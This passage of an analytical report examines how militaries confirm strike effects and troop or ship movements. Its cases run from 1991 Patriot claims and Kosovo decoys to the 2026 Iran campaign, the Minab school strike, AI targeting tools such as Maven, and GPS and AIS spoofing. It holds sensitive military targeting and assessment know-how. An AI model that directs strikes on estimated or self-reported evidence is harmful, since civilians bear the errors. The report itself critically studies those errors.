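A second bomb raises this to about 92 percent if its failures are unrelated to the first one's. The estimate assumes that the planners chose the right spot. If there is a 10 percent chance that both bombs were aimed at an empty building because of an old map, the figure falls to about 82 percent, and extra bombs on the same coordinates cannot raise it above 90 percent.

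Doctrine labels an estimated assessment only "possible", however reliable the weapon, because the estimate rests on the weapon's record and nobody has observed the target. On the confidence scale, however, 71 percent would count as "probable", so the label is better read here as a warning about the evidence than as a probability. Software that converts the label back into a number will misread it, and might schedule a second attack on a target that the first one probably damaged. If the software instead uses the 71 percent and drops the label, it might treat an unobserved strike the same as an observed one.

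Such estimates are useful for groups of targets. A planner who has attacked 100 similar targets can expect roughly 71 to be damaged and can set aside aircraft for the other 29 or so, without knowing which they are. For any single target, the estimate could have been calculated before takeoff, and it would be the same even if the bomb had failed to explode.

### Patriot interceptions in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and US Army Patriot batteries tried to intercept them. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), 88 Scuds reached Saudi or Israeli airspace. Television viewers saw bright flashes in the night sky, many of which officials presented as successful interceptions.

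An interception is difficult to assess because the Patriot explodes near the Scud at high speed, and pieces of both fall over a wide area. The warhead may be among the pieces and may still explode when it lands, in which case the Patriot has hit the missile without doing much to protect the people below. Iraq had also welded its Scuds poorly, and some that no Patriot had engaged broke up on the way down, with warheads that failed to explode or burned only in part. Assessors had counted these same signs as evidence of a kill when a Patriot had been fired.

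Some arithmetic with invented figures shows how weak that evidence is. Say that 40 percent of interceptors really hit, that every Scud breaks up after a hit, and that half of all the others break up anyway. The chance that a hit caused an observed break-up is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50) ≈ 57 percent

Assessors who count every break-up as a kill would then report success in 70 percent of engagements, when the real figure is 40.

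The Army lowered its initial claims after the war, but the Patriot project manager still reported success against 70 percent of the Iraqi Scuds. The US General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined his evidence. Its April 1992 report, *Operation Desert Storm*, concluded that the two main documents behind the 70 percent figure did not support it. A second report that September, also titled *Operation Desert Storm*, sorted the engagements by the quality of their evidence. About 9 percent had strong evidence that the target was destroyed, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments embedded in it. Another 16 percent had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that the interceptor came close.

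There was good proof that the Patriot succeeded in nine percent of its engagements. This figure is sometimes mistaken for its success rate, which may have been higher. The Army had not collected the performance data that would have settled the matter, so three quarters of the engagements lacked even weak evidence. A professor argued that the Patriot had destroyed no Scud warheads, relying heavily on 140 videos by television crews, but experts whom GAO (1992) consulted judged such video unreliable for telling hits from misses, partly because it lacked depth and the image quality was poor.

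The Army's assessment was also not independent, because the nine officials who scored the engagements came from the Patriot programme office and related bodies. They had a stake in the result, and the evidence was ambiguous enough that they could have read it in their favour without being dishonest.

GAO later found the same tendency in claims about bombing. Its declassified review of the air campaign, *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), covered the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs, all of which had a reputation for precision. It found that many postwar claims by the manufacturers and the Defense Department were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify, and that several major targets had suffered less damage than the department had told Congress. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, United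 Nations inspections after the war suggested that bombing Scuds on the ground had also hurt the Scud force less than expected.

### Kosovo in 1999

NATO aircraft attacked Yugoslav tanks, troop carriers and guns in Kosovo for weeks in the spring of 1999, often from above 10,000 feet to stay clear of air defences. Yugoslav troops hid their vehicles and built decoys. They protected one important bridge by building a fake one from polyethylene sheeting 300 metres away, which NATO "destroyed" many times, according to The Independent. They also made fake tanks by laying black logs across old lorry wheels. These looked real from the air, and NATO hit them too.

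A pilot who reported hitting such a tank was often right that there had been an explosion, and camera footage would have shown it too. But the pilot had misidentified the target, and the footage would not have revealed the error. A second look from the same height would probably have led to the same mistake.

After the war, NATO could check on foot. In July, 35 experts visited 429 locations and interviewed witnesses. On 16 September, General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, published a revised assessment that drew on many other sources besides the ground survey. The Independent set the new figures against the alliance's claims at the end of the war:

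| Target | Claim at the end of the war | Revised figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 110 | 93 | −15% |
| Armoured troop carriers | 210 | 153 | −27% |
| Artillery and mortars | 449 | 389 | −13% |

The revised figures suggest that NATO had overclaimed by a moderate amount, which a headquarters could tolerate, but they rest on uneven evidence. The British defence minister John Spellar told Parliament that the figure of 93 included self-propelled guns as well as tanks, and damaged vehicles as well as destroyed ones (Hansard, 2000). Physical evidence on the ground accounted for 26 of the 93, of which 14 were tanks. NATO relied on other sources for the remaining 67.

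The standard for validating an aircrew's report was low. One corroborating item was enough, which could be satellite or aircraft imagery, human intelligence, a forward air controller's sighting or the cockpit video. Cockpit video can confirm where a bomb fell, but it does little to correct a crew that mistook a decoy for a tank.

In May 2000, *Newsweek* accused investigators of suppressing an earlier report with much lower numbers and inflating the later ones. The US Air Force's defenders reasonably replied that the earlier report was a working draft with a limited scope. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) says it came from one part of the survey team, which was studying the effects of munitions on equipment still in Kosovo. The draft covered only mobile targets and used data from July, according to the same magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*. By then, the Yugoslav army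 had left the province and could have taken wrecks with it, so the absence of a wreck did not prove that a strike had missed.

NATO destroyed at least 26 tanks and self-propelled guns, and the number it hit may have been anywhere between that and about 93. Even with free access to the battlefield a month after the fighting, a survey team could not establish the exact number, because the enemy could have moved the evidence.

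### Drone video in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine now film much of what they strike, which removes some of the difficulty NATO had over Kosovo. Small attack drones fly within metres of a vehicle before they explode, so their pilots see it up close and are less likely to mistake a pile of logs on wheels for a tank. Often a second drone hovers nearby and keeps filming after the first one explodes. The second drone costs little, and its crew knows within minutes whether the vehicle is burning.

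The attacking drone's own video is weaker evidence than it looks. It ends at impact, but it can also end a few metres short if a jammer cuts the signal, and the two are hard to tell apart on screen. Even a hit may only bend a protective cage or break a track. Crews sometimes abandon damaged vehicles that their own side later recovers and repairs, so footage of men running from a tank shows only that the tank was out of action at the time.

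Counting hits from a set of video clips is harder than judging a single clip. When three crews attack the same tank, each may have genuine video of a hit, and counting the videos gives three tanks instead of one. Units also have reason to keep and submit videos of their successes, especially in Ukraine, where the government rewards recorded hits. An outsider who sees 30 clips of successful attacks cannot work out the success rate without knowing how many launches there were. A headquarters can deal with both problems by requiring units to report the location and time of each attack and to record every launch, including failed ones.

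The effects of a drone strike can be confirmed most strongly when the target is a vehicle in the open and a separate crew films it until it burns out. The video then confirms both physical and functional damage, because a burnt-out tank does not return to service. If the vehicle does not burn, the video can confirm only that it was hit.

### Fordow after June 2025

Close-up video cannot show the damage to a target inside a mountain, such as Iran's Fordow enrichment plant. US bombers attacked Fordow and two other nuclear sites on 22 June 2025 with bombs that burrow before they explode. President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed it by months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded at a press conference by citing CIA, Israeli and international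 reports that the strikes had "severely damaged" the programme and set it back by years, according to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*. At the same press conference, General Caine left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies.

Much of this dispute was about different levels of damage. Satellite images showed where the bombs had entered the ridge, which was good evidence that they had arrived as planned, but the images did not show whether the centrifuges below still worked. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said within days that they could not be working, given the power of the bombs and how badly centrifuges tolerate vibration. This was a fair inference from sound physics, but like an estimated damage assessment, it was made without anyone having seen the hall. How long the programme needed to recover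 also depended on things away from Fordow, including the uranium that Iran had already enriched, any spare centrifuges and the people who knew how to use them.

The *Washington Post* then reported on intercepted Iranian messages suggesting that the damage was less devastating than expected. Just Security described the intercept as one more ambiguous data point. Intercepts are appealing evidence because they come from the target's side, but officials in Tehran may not have known the state of the hall either, and they could have guessed that someone was listening.

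More than eight months after the strikes, CBS News still described the extent of the damage to the programme as unclear. By late January 2026, Iran had put roofs over damaged buildings at Natanz and other sites, possibly so that it could salvage material, and the roofs also blocked the view from satellites. Within weeks, a new campaign was under way, and images of Natanz from 1 and 2 March showed fresh damage to its buildings. Anyone inspecting the site now would have to distinguish the effects of the two campaigns from each other and from the repairs made between them.

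### The 2026 campaign against Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day of this campaign, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). That is about one every 86 seconds, but the pace then fell. U.S. Central Command's *OPERATION EPIC FURY FACT SHEET THE FIRST 13 DAYS* (2026) puts the total at about 6,000 by the thirteenth day, and its *OPERATION EPIC FURY FACT SHEET THE FIRST 29 DAYS* (2026) puts it above 11,000 by 28 March. After 38 days the total was 13,000, an average of about 340 a day.

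At the earlier figure of 20 minutes per assessment, the first day's targets alone would take 333 hours to assess, or 42 analysts working eight-hour shifts, which the United States could supply. Twenty minutes is plausible for comparing two pictures of a radar, but a tunnel or a headquarters building would take far longer, and the evidence might not exist at all.

These totals count targets "struck", which makes them measures of performance. A bomb that hit an empty shelter adds as much to them as one that destroyed a missile launcher. The categories in the White House's accounting of 8 April, such as 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets, have the same limitation. Central Command's fact sheets gave a result only for ships, listing more than 150 as "damaged or destroyed" by 28 March. That phrase covers anything from a scorched deck to a sunken frigate.

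Officials credited part of the tempo to AI. The *Washington Post*, as quoted by Defense One, reported that AI tools were helping to choose targets and "assess battle damage". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven and Claude worked together. After an attack, the system can review damage assessment reports and automatically produce new target lists within minutes. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that use of Maven on classified networks rose by 89 percent from one month to the next (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026). That figure does not measure the quality of Maven's damage assessments, and the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what the software had produced in the Iran conflict.

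Klare's description suggests that the gain is in reading speed. Reading 1,000 damage reports in minutes removes a real delay, but someone or something has to observe the target before there is a report to read. Without that observation, faster reading can do harm. If a target is listed as "destroyed" when its damage was only estimated, it drops off the next list, and nobody has a reason to look at it again. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in May that he wanted human and machine to work as a team to reduce errors. For damage assessment, that depends on whether the human sees the original image or only the software's summary.

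People outside the US government found it harder to check. Planet Labs withheld images covering 29 of the 38 days. When it restored access, it released roughly 250,000 high-resolution images covering nearly 800 military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. The BBC examined the images, mainly those of areas around Isfahan and Bushehr, and found wrecked ammunition stores, hangars, shipyards and headquarters. At least 60 facilities at one air force base near Isfahan appeared heavily damaged. Limits remained at that point for most of the Middle East, including Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the BBC's work.

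Jeremy Binnie, a Middle East specialist at Janes, told the BBC that the visible damage was consistent with US and Israeli accounts of a broad campaign. This supports the general claim that the strikes did great physical damage. But it is not a revision of the official totals like the one NATO made to its own in 1999, because nobody compared the images with a list of 13,000 targets, and the totals did not include how many of those targets the strikes had put out of action.

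Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences also used satellite images to assess damage from Iranian attacks on US bases in the region. Dnevni avaz's *Kineska analiza uzdrmala tvrdnje Vašingtona i Teherana* (2026), a Bosnian newspaper report, presented the results as a blow to the claims of both Washington and Tehran. Washington cannot easily influence such a source, but that doesn't make it neutral, because Tehran and Beijing have their own interests in the answer.

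### Which strikes pass the three tests

The table shows the results of the three tests for each kind of target, assuming that the sensor crew finds the target using its own information and that the commander can wait minutes for a drone pass or about a day for a satellite pass.

| Target | Physical damage | Functional damage |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Passes, once analysts have ruled out a decoy | Passes until the enemy repairs or bypasses it |
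| Runway | Passes | Passes for a few hours at a time |
| Radar or vehicle in the open | Passes if the damage is visible | Passes if it burns out, otherwise uncertain |
| Vehicle under camouflage | Usually fails | Fails |
| Target of an airburst | Often fails | Depends on signals, such as a radar that stays silent |
| Inside of a building | Passes for the roof and walls only | Fails unless the function shows outside |
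| Tunnel or buried plant | Passes for the entrance only | Fails, sometimes for months |
| Missile in flight | Needs radar records or debris | Passes: either the warhead exploded on the defended area or it did not |

The last row needs a qualification. People on the ground know within minutes whether a warhead has exploded in their city, without relying on the battery's software. That is much too late for the battery, which has seconds to decide whether to fire a second interceptor at the same missile. An intact city also doesn't prove that the interceptor worked, because the Scud may have been heading for the desert or carrying a dud warhead. An agent that learned from such outcomes which tactics succeed could repeat the Army's 1991 error much faster. Recording radar data from every engagement, and comparing the missiles that batteries fired at with those they didn't, would remove much of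 that risk at low cost.

No kind of strike allows reliable confirmation of its effect on the target system as a whole. The evidence is how the enemy behaves over days or weeks, and by then other strikes, repairs and changes of plan have also affected that behavior. If an agent is ordered to drop a span of a known bridge, a drone can confirm the result before the agent's next decision. But the drone's picture can't establish whether the agent has carried out an order to stop supplies from crossing the river.

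## What a confirmed strike leaves unknown

Drone footage can confirm that a bridge span has fallen, but it would look the same if only civilians had used the bridge. Strikes go wrong in two ways. In an execution error, the force fails to do what it intended to its chosen target, perhaps because the bomb misses or the fuze fails. In a selection error, the force does what it intended, but to something it should not have attacked. Damage assessment detects execution errors but rarely selection errors, because the analyst checks the damage against the order, and in a selection error the order itself is wrong.

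### The school at Minab

Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School stood within 100 yards of a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, southern Iran. In 2013 the building was part of the base's compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school had a website and was active on social media, Military Times noted.

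The US target database still listed the site as a Guard facility. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a software tool that wasn't linked to the database. Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the record. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and that its automated successor is years late. It also cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, the pictures were taken in about 2019, when the fence and the painted walls were already there, and the analysts who used them overlooked this evidence.

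The targeting system also contained warnings that some Iranian records needed a fresh review. Senior commanders set these warnings aside to move quickly, according to a CNN report relayed in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Analysts had updated mobile and high-threat sites first, which left fixed sites like this one largely unverified. Nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one, reviewed the site.

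Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds on 28 February 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, yet in July President Trump said he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The Pentagon's report was nearly complete by mid-October, but officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Much of what outsiders know about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

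### What a damage assessment would have found

An image taken that afternoon would have shown a wrecked two-storey building at the coordinates in the order. An analyst working from the target record could have correctly reported severe physical damage. The analyst could also have reported the loss of a naval facility's function, which would have been meaningless because the building had no naval function to lose. Images from a partner's satellite and a separately crewed drone would also have correctly shown that the missiles hit the building.

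Accurate confirmation can add to the harm when the target list contains errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a list of 1,000 targets has 20 wrong entries and that each strike has a 90 percent chance of hitting. The first round hits 900 targets, including 18 wrong ones. A perfect damage sensor identifies the 100 misses, and the headquarters attacks those again. The second round raises the share of targets hit from 90 to 99 percent, but it also raises the number of wrong targets hit from 18 to about 20.

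Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions reports of two strikes at Minab about 40 minutes apart. If that interval is right, a drone over the first impact might have shown children or rescuers in time for someone to divert the second missile. The analyst would have had to look for people as well as damage, and to question the target record because of what the footage showed.

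### The dispute over AI

In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who blamed the people who compile target lists. Officials from the Pentagon inquiry gave the Los Angeles Times a more mixed account, saying that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the Maven targeting system and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

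These accounts are mostly compatible. People created the wrong record and left it uncorrected for years. Planners then fed it into Maven along with many others, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare a target list from hours to minutes, which left people less time to notice a mistake. Neither account involves a language model picking the school out of satellite images.

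Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the error, because software can compare old and new images in detail, and a simple internet search would have found the school. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-reads the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies, but we can't tell how well it works without knowing how many errors it missed.

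Military Times cites Pentagon data in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures measure recognition of objects in images, but at Minab the building was easy to see and the mistake was about what it was used for.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In the last days of the US evacuation from Kabul, American operators followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. They believed the driver was preparing an attack for the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and they fired a missile at the car in a courtyard. Central Command said the same day that significant secondary explosions indicated a large quantity of explosives in the car. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, cited the secondary explosion when he defended the strike three days later.

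The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had no bomb. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. *New York Times* reporters who examined the courtyard found no sign of a second large blast. When the military admitted its mistake on 17 September, it suggested that a propane tank had probably caused the apparent explosion.

A second blast is a poor test of whether a car held a bomb, because fuel or cooking gas can also explode. The staff made the same mistake as the officers who counted every broken Scud as a Patriot success. Even if the test were reliable, the absence of a second blast would have revealed an error only after the strike, too late to save the people in the courtyard.

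Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that he had found no violation of the law. He blamed the outcome on execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. His "execution errors" included mistakes in the procedure that led to the strike. The missile hit the car the crew had aimed at, so under a narrower definition of execution, this was an error in selecting the target.

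### Finding the dead

Before a strike, planners estimate the probable harm to civilians from the weapon's power, the distance to other buildings and the number of people likely to be in them. Afterwards, in a collateral damage assessment, assessors try to establish what harm the strike did. A mistake in the target record can distort both. If the record describes a school as a naval building, planners will treat the pupils as part of the target, and an assessor who trusts the record will look for civilian harm only in the houses next door.

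A picture of a collapsed building shows how much of it fell, but not how many people are under it. To find out, rescuers have to lift the slabs, match remains to names, and compare their list with hospital and burial records. Investigators then need to establish which of the dead were civilians and whose weapon killed them. The attacker can rarely send anyone to do this during a war, and local officials may have reasons to inflate or hide the death toll.

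Some attacks that harm civilians leave little rubble. On the same day as the Minab strike, US forces attacked Lamerd with a weapon that dispersed tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area. The attack killed 22 people, according to the UN mission's report, as described in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Buildings hit by such a weapon may look largely intact in an overhead image.

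Published tolls for Minab still differ. The article *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود* in the Iranian newspaper Kayhan uses figures from the Fars news agency.

| Whose figure | Reported in | Killed in all | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | Straight Arrow News | 182, including 14 teachers | 168 |
| Fars | Kayhan | 168 | About 120 pupils |
| UN and Iranian officials | Military Times | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
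| Amnesty International | Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| Press account of June 2026 | Los Angeles Times | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| Press account of September 2026 | Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The figure 168 appears both as the number of children killed and as the total killed, so one use is probably wrong. Most of the other sources put the number of children near 120, which makes 168 more plausible as the total. But several of these sources may have relied on the same local list, so their agreement may be weak evidence. In March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that only sources close to the Iranian government had confirmed any toll, and that the new graves in satellite images did not match the reported number. Counting graves is a weak check, since families may bury their dead elsewhere.

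### Two ways of counting in Somalia

The gap between military and independent counts is much wider in Somalia, where the United States has carried out air strikes since 2007. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, collects local news, photographs, social media posts, official statements and released military files. It grades each report and counts incidents that it rates at least "fair" or that US forces have confirmed. On that basis, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths at 91 to 167, while US forces had confirmed five.

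US Africa Command, which conducts the strikes, accepts responsibility only on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it was more likely than not responsible. This standard is reasonable for a single case but can make a total misleading. If ten incidents each have a 40 percent chance of being real, the command records none, although about four probably happened. The command also has little evidence from the ground. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reported that after a strike in July 2021, the command initially assessed that no civilians had been hurt, "given the remote nature" of the location. Like an estimated damage assessment, this inference could be made without anyone looking at the site.

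The strikes on the town of Jamaame in November 2025 show how hard it can be to settle a single incident. elDiarioAR's *Asesinados al volver del colegio* reports that *The Guardian* reconstructed the attack from photographs, videos, witness accounts and X-rays of children's shrapnel wounds, and concluded that it had killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency also recorded 12 civilian deaths, but its count covered the following three days and included ground fighting as well as air strikes. About eleven months after the attack, Africa Command said the evidence did not meet its standard, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*. It did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses.

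Airwars' figures are also uncertain, because other states carry out strikes in Somalia and a broad count may attribute some of them to the United States, as New America warned in *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes*. The military's count has a more serious weakness. The intelligence that led the military to attack a house may also lead it to classify the dead inside as fighters, so when that intelligence is wrong, the military may leave the civilians it killed out of the civilian toll.

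### Maven's early years

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars study, used the record from Somalia to examine the early use of Maven. US forces introduced Maven's image-recognition software there in December 2017. The study found that civilian harm increased after that and found no evidence that the software reduced it.

The increase alone does not show that Maven caused the deaths. US forces carried out 48 strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years in office and 219 during Trump's first four, according to The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*. That is about nine times as many a year, so total civilian deaths could have risen even if each strike had become safer. The Nation's *Death From Above* describes how the military had also loosened its targeting rules and had poor information from the ground. Outsiders can't compare the strikes that used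 Maven with the rest, because the information about which ones used it remains classified. The study's case is stronger against the claim that Maven has made strikes safer, because supporting that claim requires evidence of fewer deaths.

Shabibi also describes a strike in which the software's detection was correct but the decision to attack may have been wrong. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

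### Checking the target before the strike

A strike's effects can only be confirmed after the attack, so only a separate check beforehand can stop an error in target selection from killing anyone. For a fixed target, an analyst can compare a recent image with the one used for the target record, search maps and business listings, and ask what the building is now used for. If this takes 30 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts.

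Suppose this check finds 16 of the 20 wrong entries in the earlier example but also flags 5 percent of the 980 good ones. Commanders then have to review 49 valid targets again before they attack. That delay matters when a missile launcher is about to move, but much less for a building that has been on a list for ten years. A check also goes out of date. A reviewer might have been right to approve the Minab compound in 2013, but that approval was wrong once the school had its own fence and entrance.

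The person who checks a target needs evidence from outside its record. Albergotti's sources thought that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the Minab site unless they compared new photographs with old ones. In Kabul, though, fresh evidence was not enough. The operators watched the car for hours and interpreted what they saw to fit their suspicion. Said recommended stronger safeguards against confirmation bias before a strike, and one way to do this is to assign someone to argue that the target is innocent. That person also needs the power to delay the attack, because commanders preparing for the first day in Iran could read a warning that a record was out of date and approve the strike anyway.

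## Movements and deliveries

A headquarters should find it easier to confirm the movement of its own trucks, ships and supplies than the effect of a strike. It knows what it sent, the vehicle can transmit its position, and friendly troops are usually waiting at the destination. But most data about a movement come from the vehicle itself, so a fault or deception there can make everyone's map show a false position that looks precise and up to date.

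### How vehicles report where they are

A vehicle's GPS or other satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position by timing signals from several satellites. The satellites only transmit, so nobody else learns the position unless the vehicle reports it. US ground forces use Blue Force Tracking, which sends each vehicle's position by satellite to a shared digital map. Viasat, which supplies the current version, says in *Keeping the force coordinated and ready to act* that the system covers more than 100,000 vehicles and other platforms.

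Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), which helps nearby ships avoid collisions. Antennas on shore pick up these broadcasts from up to about 60 miles away, satellites receive them farther out, and public websites plot them on maps. Many aircraft broadcast their positions in a similar way.

All of these are self-reports. Three screens in a headquarters may all show a truck at a crossroads because all three get its position from the receiver in the truck. An agent that sends the truck and then reads a screen has better evidence than an acknowledgement of the order, but nobody has observed the truck.

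Position reports can also be late. Early versions of Blue Force Tracker could take up to five minutes to update, until a 2011 software change cut the delay to ten seconds or less, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2012). A helicopter flying at 240 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in five minutes. In 2008, an Army product director told Defense One that the delayed "snapshot" of aircraft positions had been good enough for five years but did not meet the stated requirement (*Blue Force Tracking system's next gen comes closer to real time*).

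The reports are cheap. Inmarsat (2022) announced a contract for the tracker's satellite service worth at most $410 million over up to five years. For 100,000 platforms, that is about $820 per platform per year, or a little over two dollars a day. Inmarsat said only that there were "tens of thousands" of platforms, so the cost of each may be two or three times as high, still far less than the price of a satellite picture.

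### Fast reports of wrong positions

In spring 2014 an Army brigade and a Marine battalion tested a new version of the tracking software in the desert of Texas and New Mexico. The services required at least 75 percent of position reports from a moving vehicle to reach others within 5 kilometres in 8 seconds. *Joint Battle Command* (2015), from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reports that the software met this requirement between moving vehicles, with 87 percent arriving in time.

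Many of the positions were wrong. Command posts sent 246,873 position messages, of which 5,737 (2.3 percent) showed the post moving, at up to 200 kilometres an hour. Staff switch the system off before they move a command post, so all of these messages were false. The software also sent 930 distress calls, all of them false. Soldiers often noticed a misplaced icon because the map showed a vehicle far away when they could see it next to them. In other cases they had to ask by radio or chat, and they lost confidence in the map.

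In a follow-up trial that autumn, some icons lagged 30 minutes to an hour behind the units they represented. A convoy travelling at 30 kilometres an hour would be 15 to 30 kilometres from its icon. Software can easily reject a report of a command post moving at 200 kilometres an hour, but an old position on the right road looks plausible because the convoy was there earlier.

These error rates come from one version of the software and are weak evidence about the tracker that soldiers use now. The flaw in the test's scoring is more widely relevant, because the requirement measured how quickly a position arrived, not whether it was correct, and the software met it while soldiers were checking its positions by radio. An agent that judges a report's accuracy by its timestamp would make the same mistake.

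### False ship tracks

Jamming blocks a navigation signal with noise, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. Either can make a ship broadcast a wrong position without its crew intending to. Schuler (2026) reported in *Electronic Fog of War* that on 10 March 2026, ships off the coast of the United Arab Emirates appeared to sail in straight lines toward the Strait of Hormuz. The tracking service MarineTraffic replayed the data and found that the tracks did not match the headings the ships were reporting. A ship's heading usually comes from a compass, which false satellite signals do not affect, so comparing heading with track can expose the error without anyone seeing the ship.

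The maritime data company Windward counted more than 1,650 ships affected by GPS interference across the region on 7 March, according to The Indian Express' *Why GPS jamming around the Strait of Hormuz*. On 21 October, it still recorded 293 jammed ships, along with 8,487 false meetings between ships, according to Gulf News' *Strait of Hormuz crisis*. There were probably so many false meetings because jammed ships often appear to be in the same spot, and 293 ships can form 42,778 pairs. An agent searching this data for tankers transferring oil at sea would have found thousands of meetings that never took place.

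Friendly jamming can also make a force lose track of its own ships. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* cites analysts who said the interference might come from the Emirates and Qatar as well as Iran. Coastal states have reason to jam because jamming can throw off satellite-guided weapons.

Ships sometimes appear in public AIS data when they have broadcast nothing. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how someone inserted false tracks of warships into the data. The investigators started with nine Swedish navy ships whose reported positions the navy had confirmed were false, found a pattern in the underlying messages, and searched for it elsewhere. Nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, had tracks with the same pattern between August 2020 and July 2021. Some of these tracks showed NATO warships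 inside Russian territorial waters.

The investigators compared the tracks of 15 of these vessels with satellite images taken at the same time, and no image showed the ship where the track put it. They also checked periods when the same ships were broadcasting normally, and a ship appeared in the right place every time, which shows that the method could find the ships when they were there. In one radar image, the 100-metre American survey ship *Bruce C. Heezen* was missing from its supposed position, although two trawlers of 27 and 35 metres were plainly visible nearby.

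Crews also falsify their ships' positions. In February 2023, four tankers broadcast elaborate false tracks in the western Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away, according to Global Fishing Watch. A working navigation receiver doesn't prevent this, because the crew controls what the transponder sends.

### Who else can see the ship

Radar is the most useful check on a ship's position because it detects the hull whether or not the ship transmits. Coastal radar does this within seconds, but its range is limited and it doesn't identify the ship. The European radar satellites that Global Fishing Watch used cover any place in Europe about every other day, work through cloud and reliably detect ships longer than 50 metres. Their images are free to anyone, whereas a commercial radar image costs $3,250 (see the earlier price table). Images two days apart are enough to check an ocean voyage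 but can miss a brief manoeuvre. One false track showed the destroyer USS *Roosevelt* entering Russian waters, but it was so brief that there was no image to check it against.

A camera at the destination can be faster and cheaper. In June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* leaving Odesa for Russian-occupied Sevastopol, but a live webcam in Odesa, along with witnesses, showed it still at the dock. A camera at a depot gate can likewise confirm where a truck is, provided it can read the number plate.

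Shipping records can expose a clumsy forgery within a day. On 22 November 2026, an Iranian supertanker named *Khat Shekan* ("Line Breaker") appeared on public ship maps, and by the next day it seemed to have passed the US blockade outside Hormuz. The ship had no International Maritime Organization number, which a vessel keeps for life, and no recorded voyages, and several other tracking services did not list it. Analysts concluded that the position was very likely fake and that the ship might not exist, according to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026). A forger who used a real tanker's identity would pass several of these checks, but would find it much harder to defeat a check against a radar image of the reported position.

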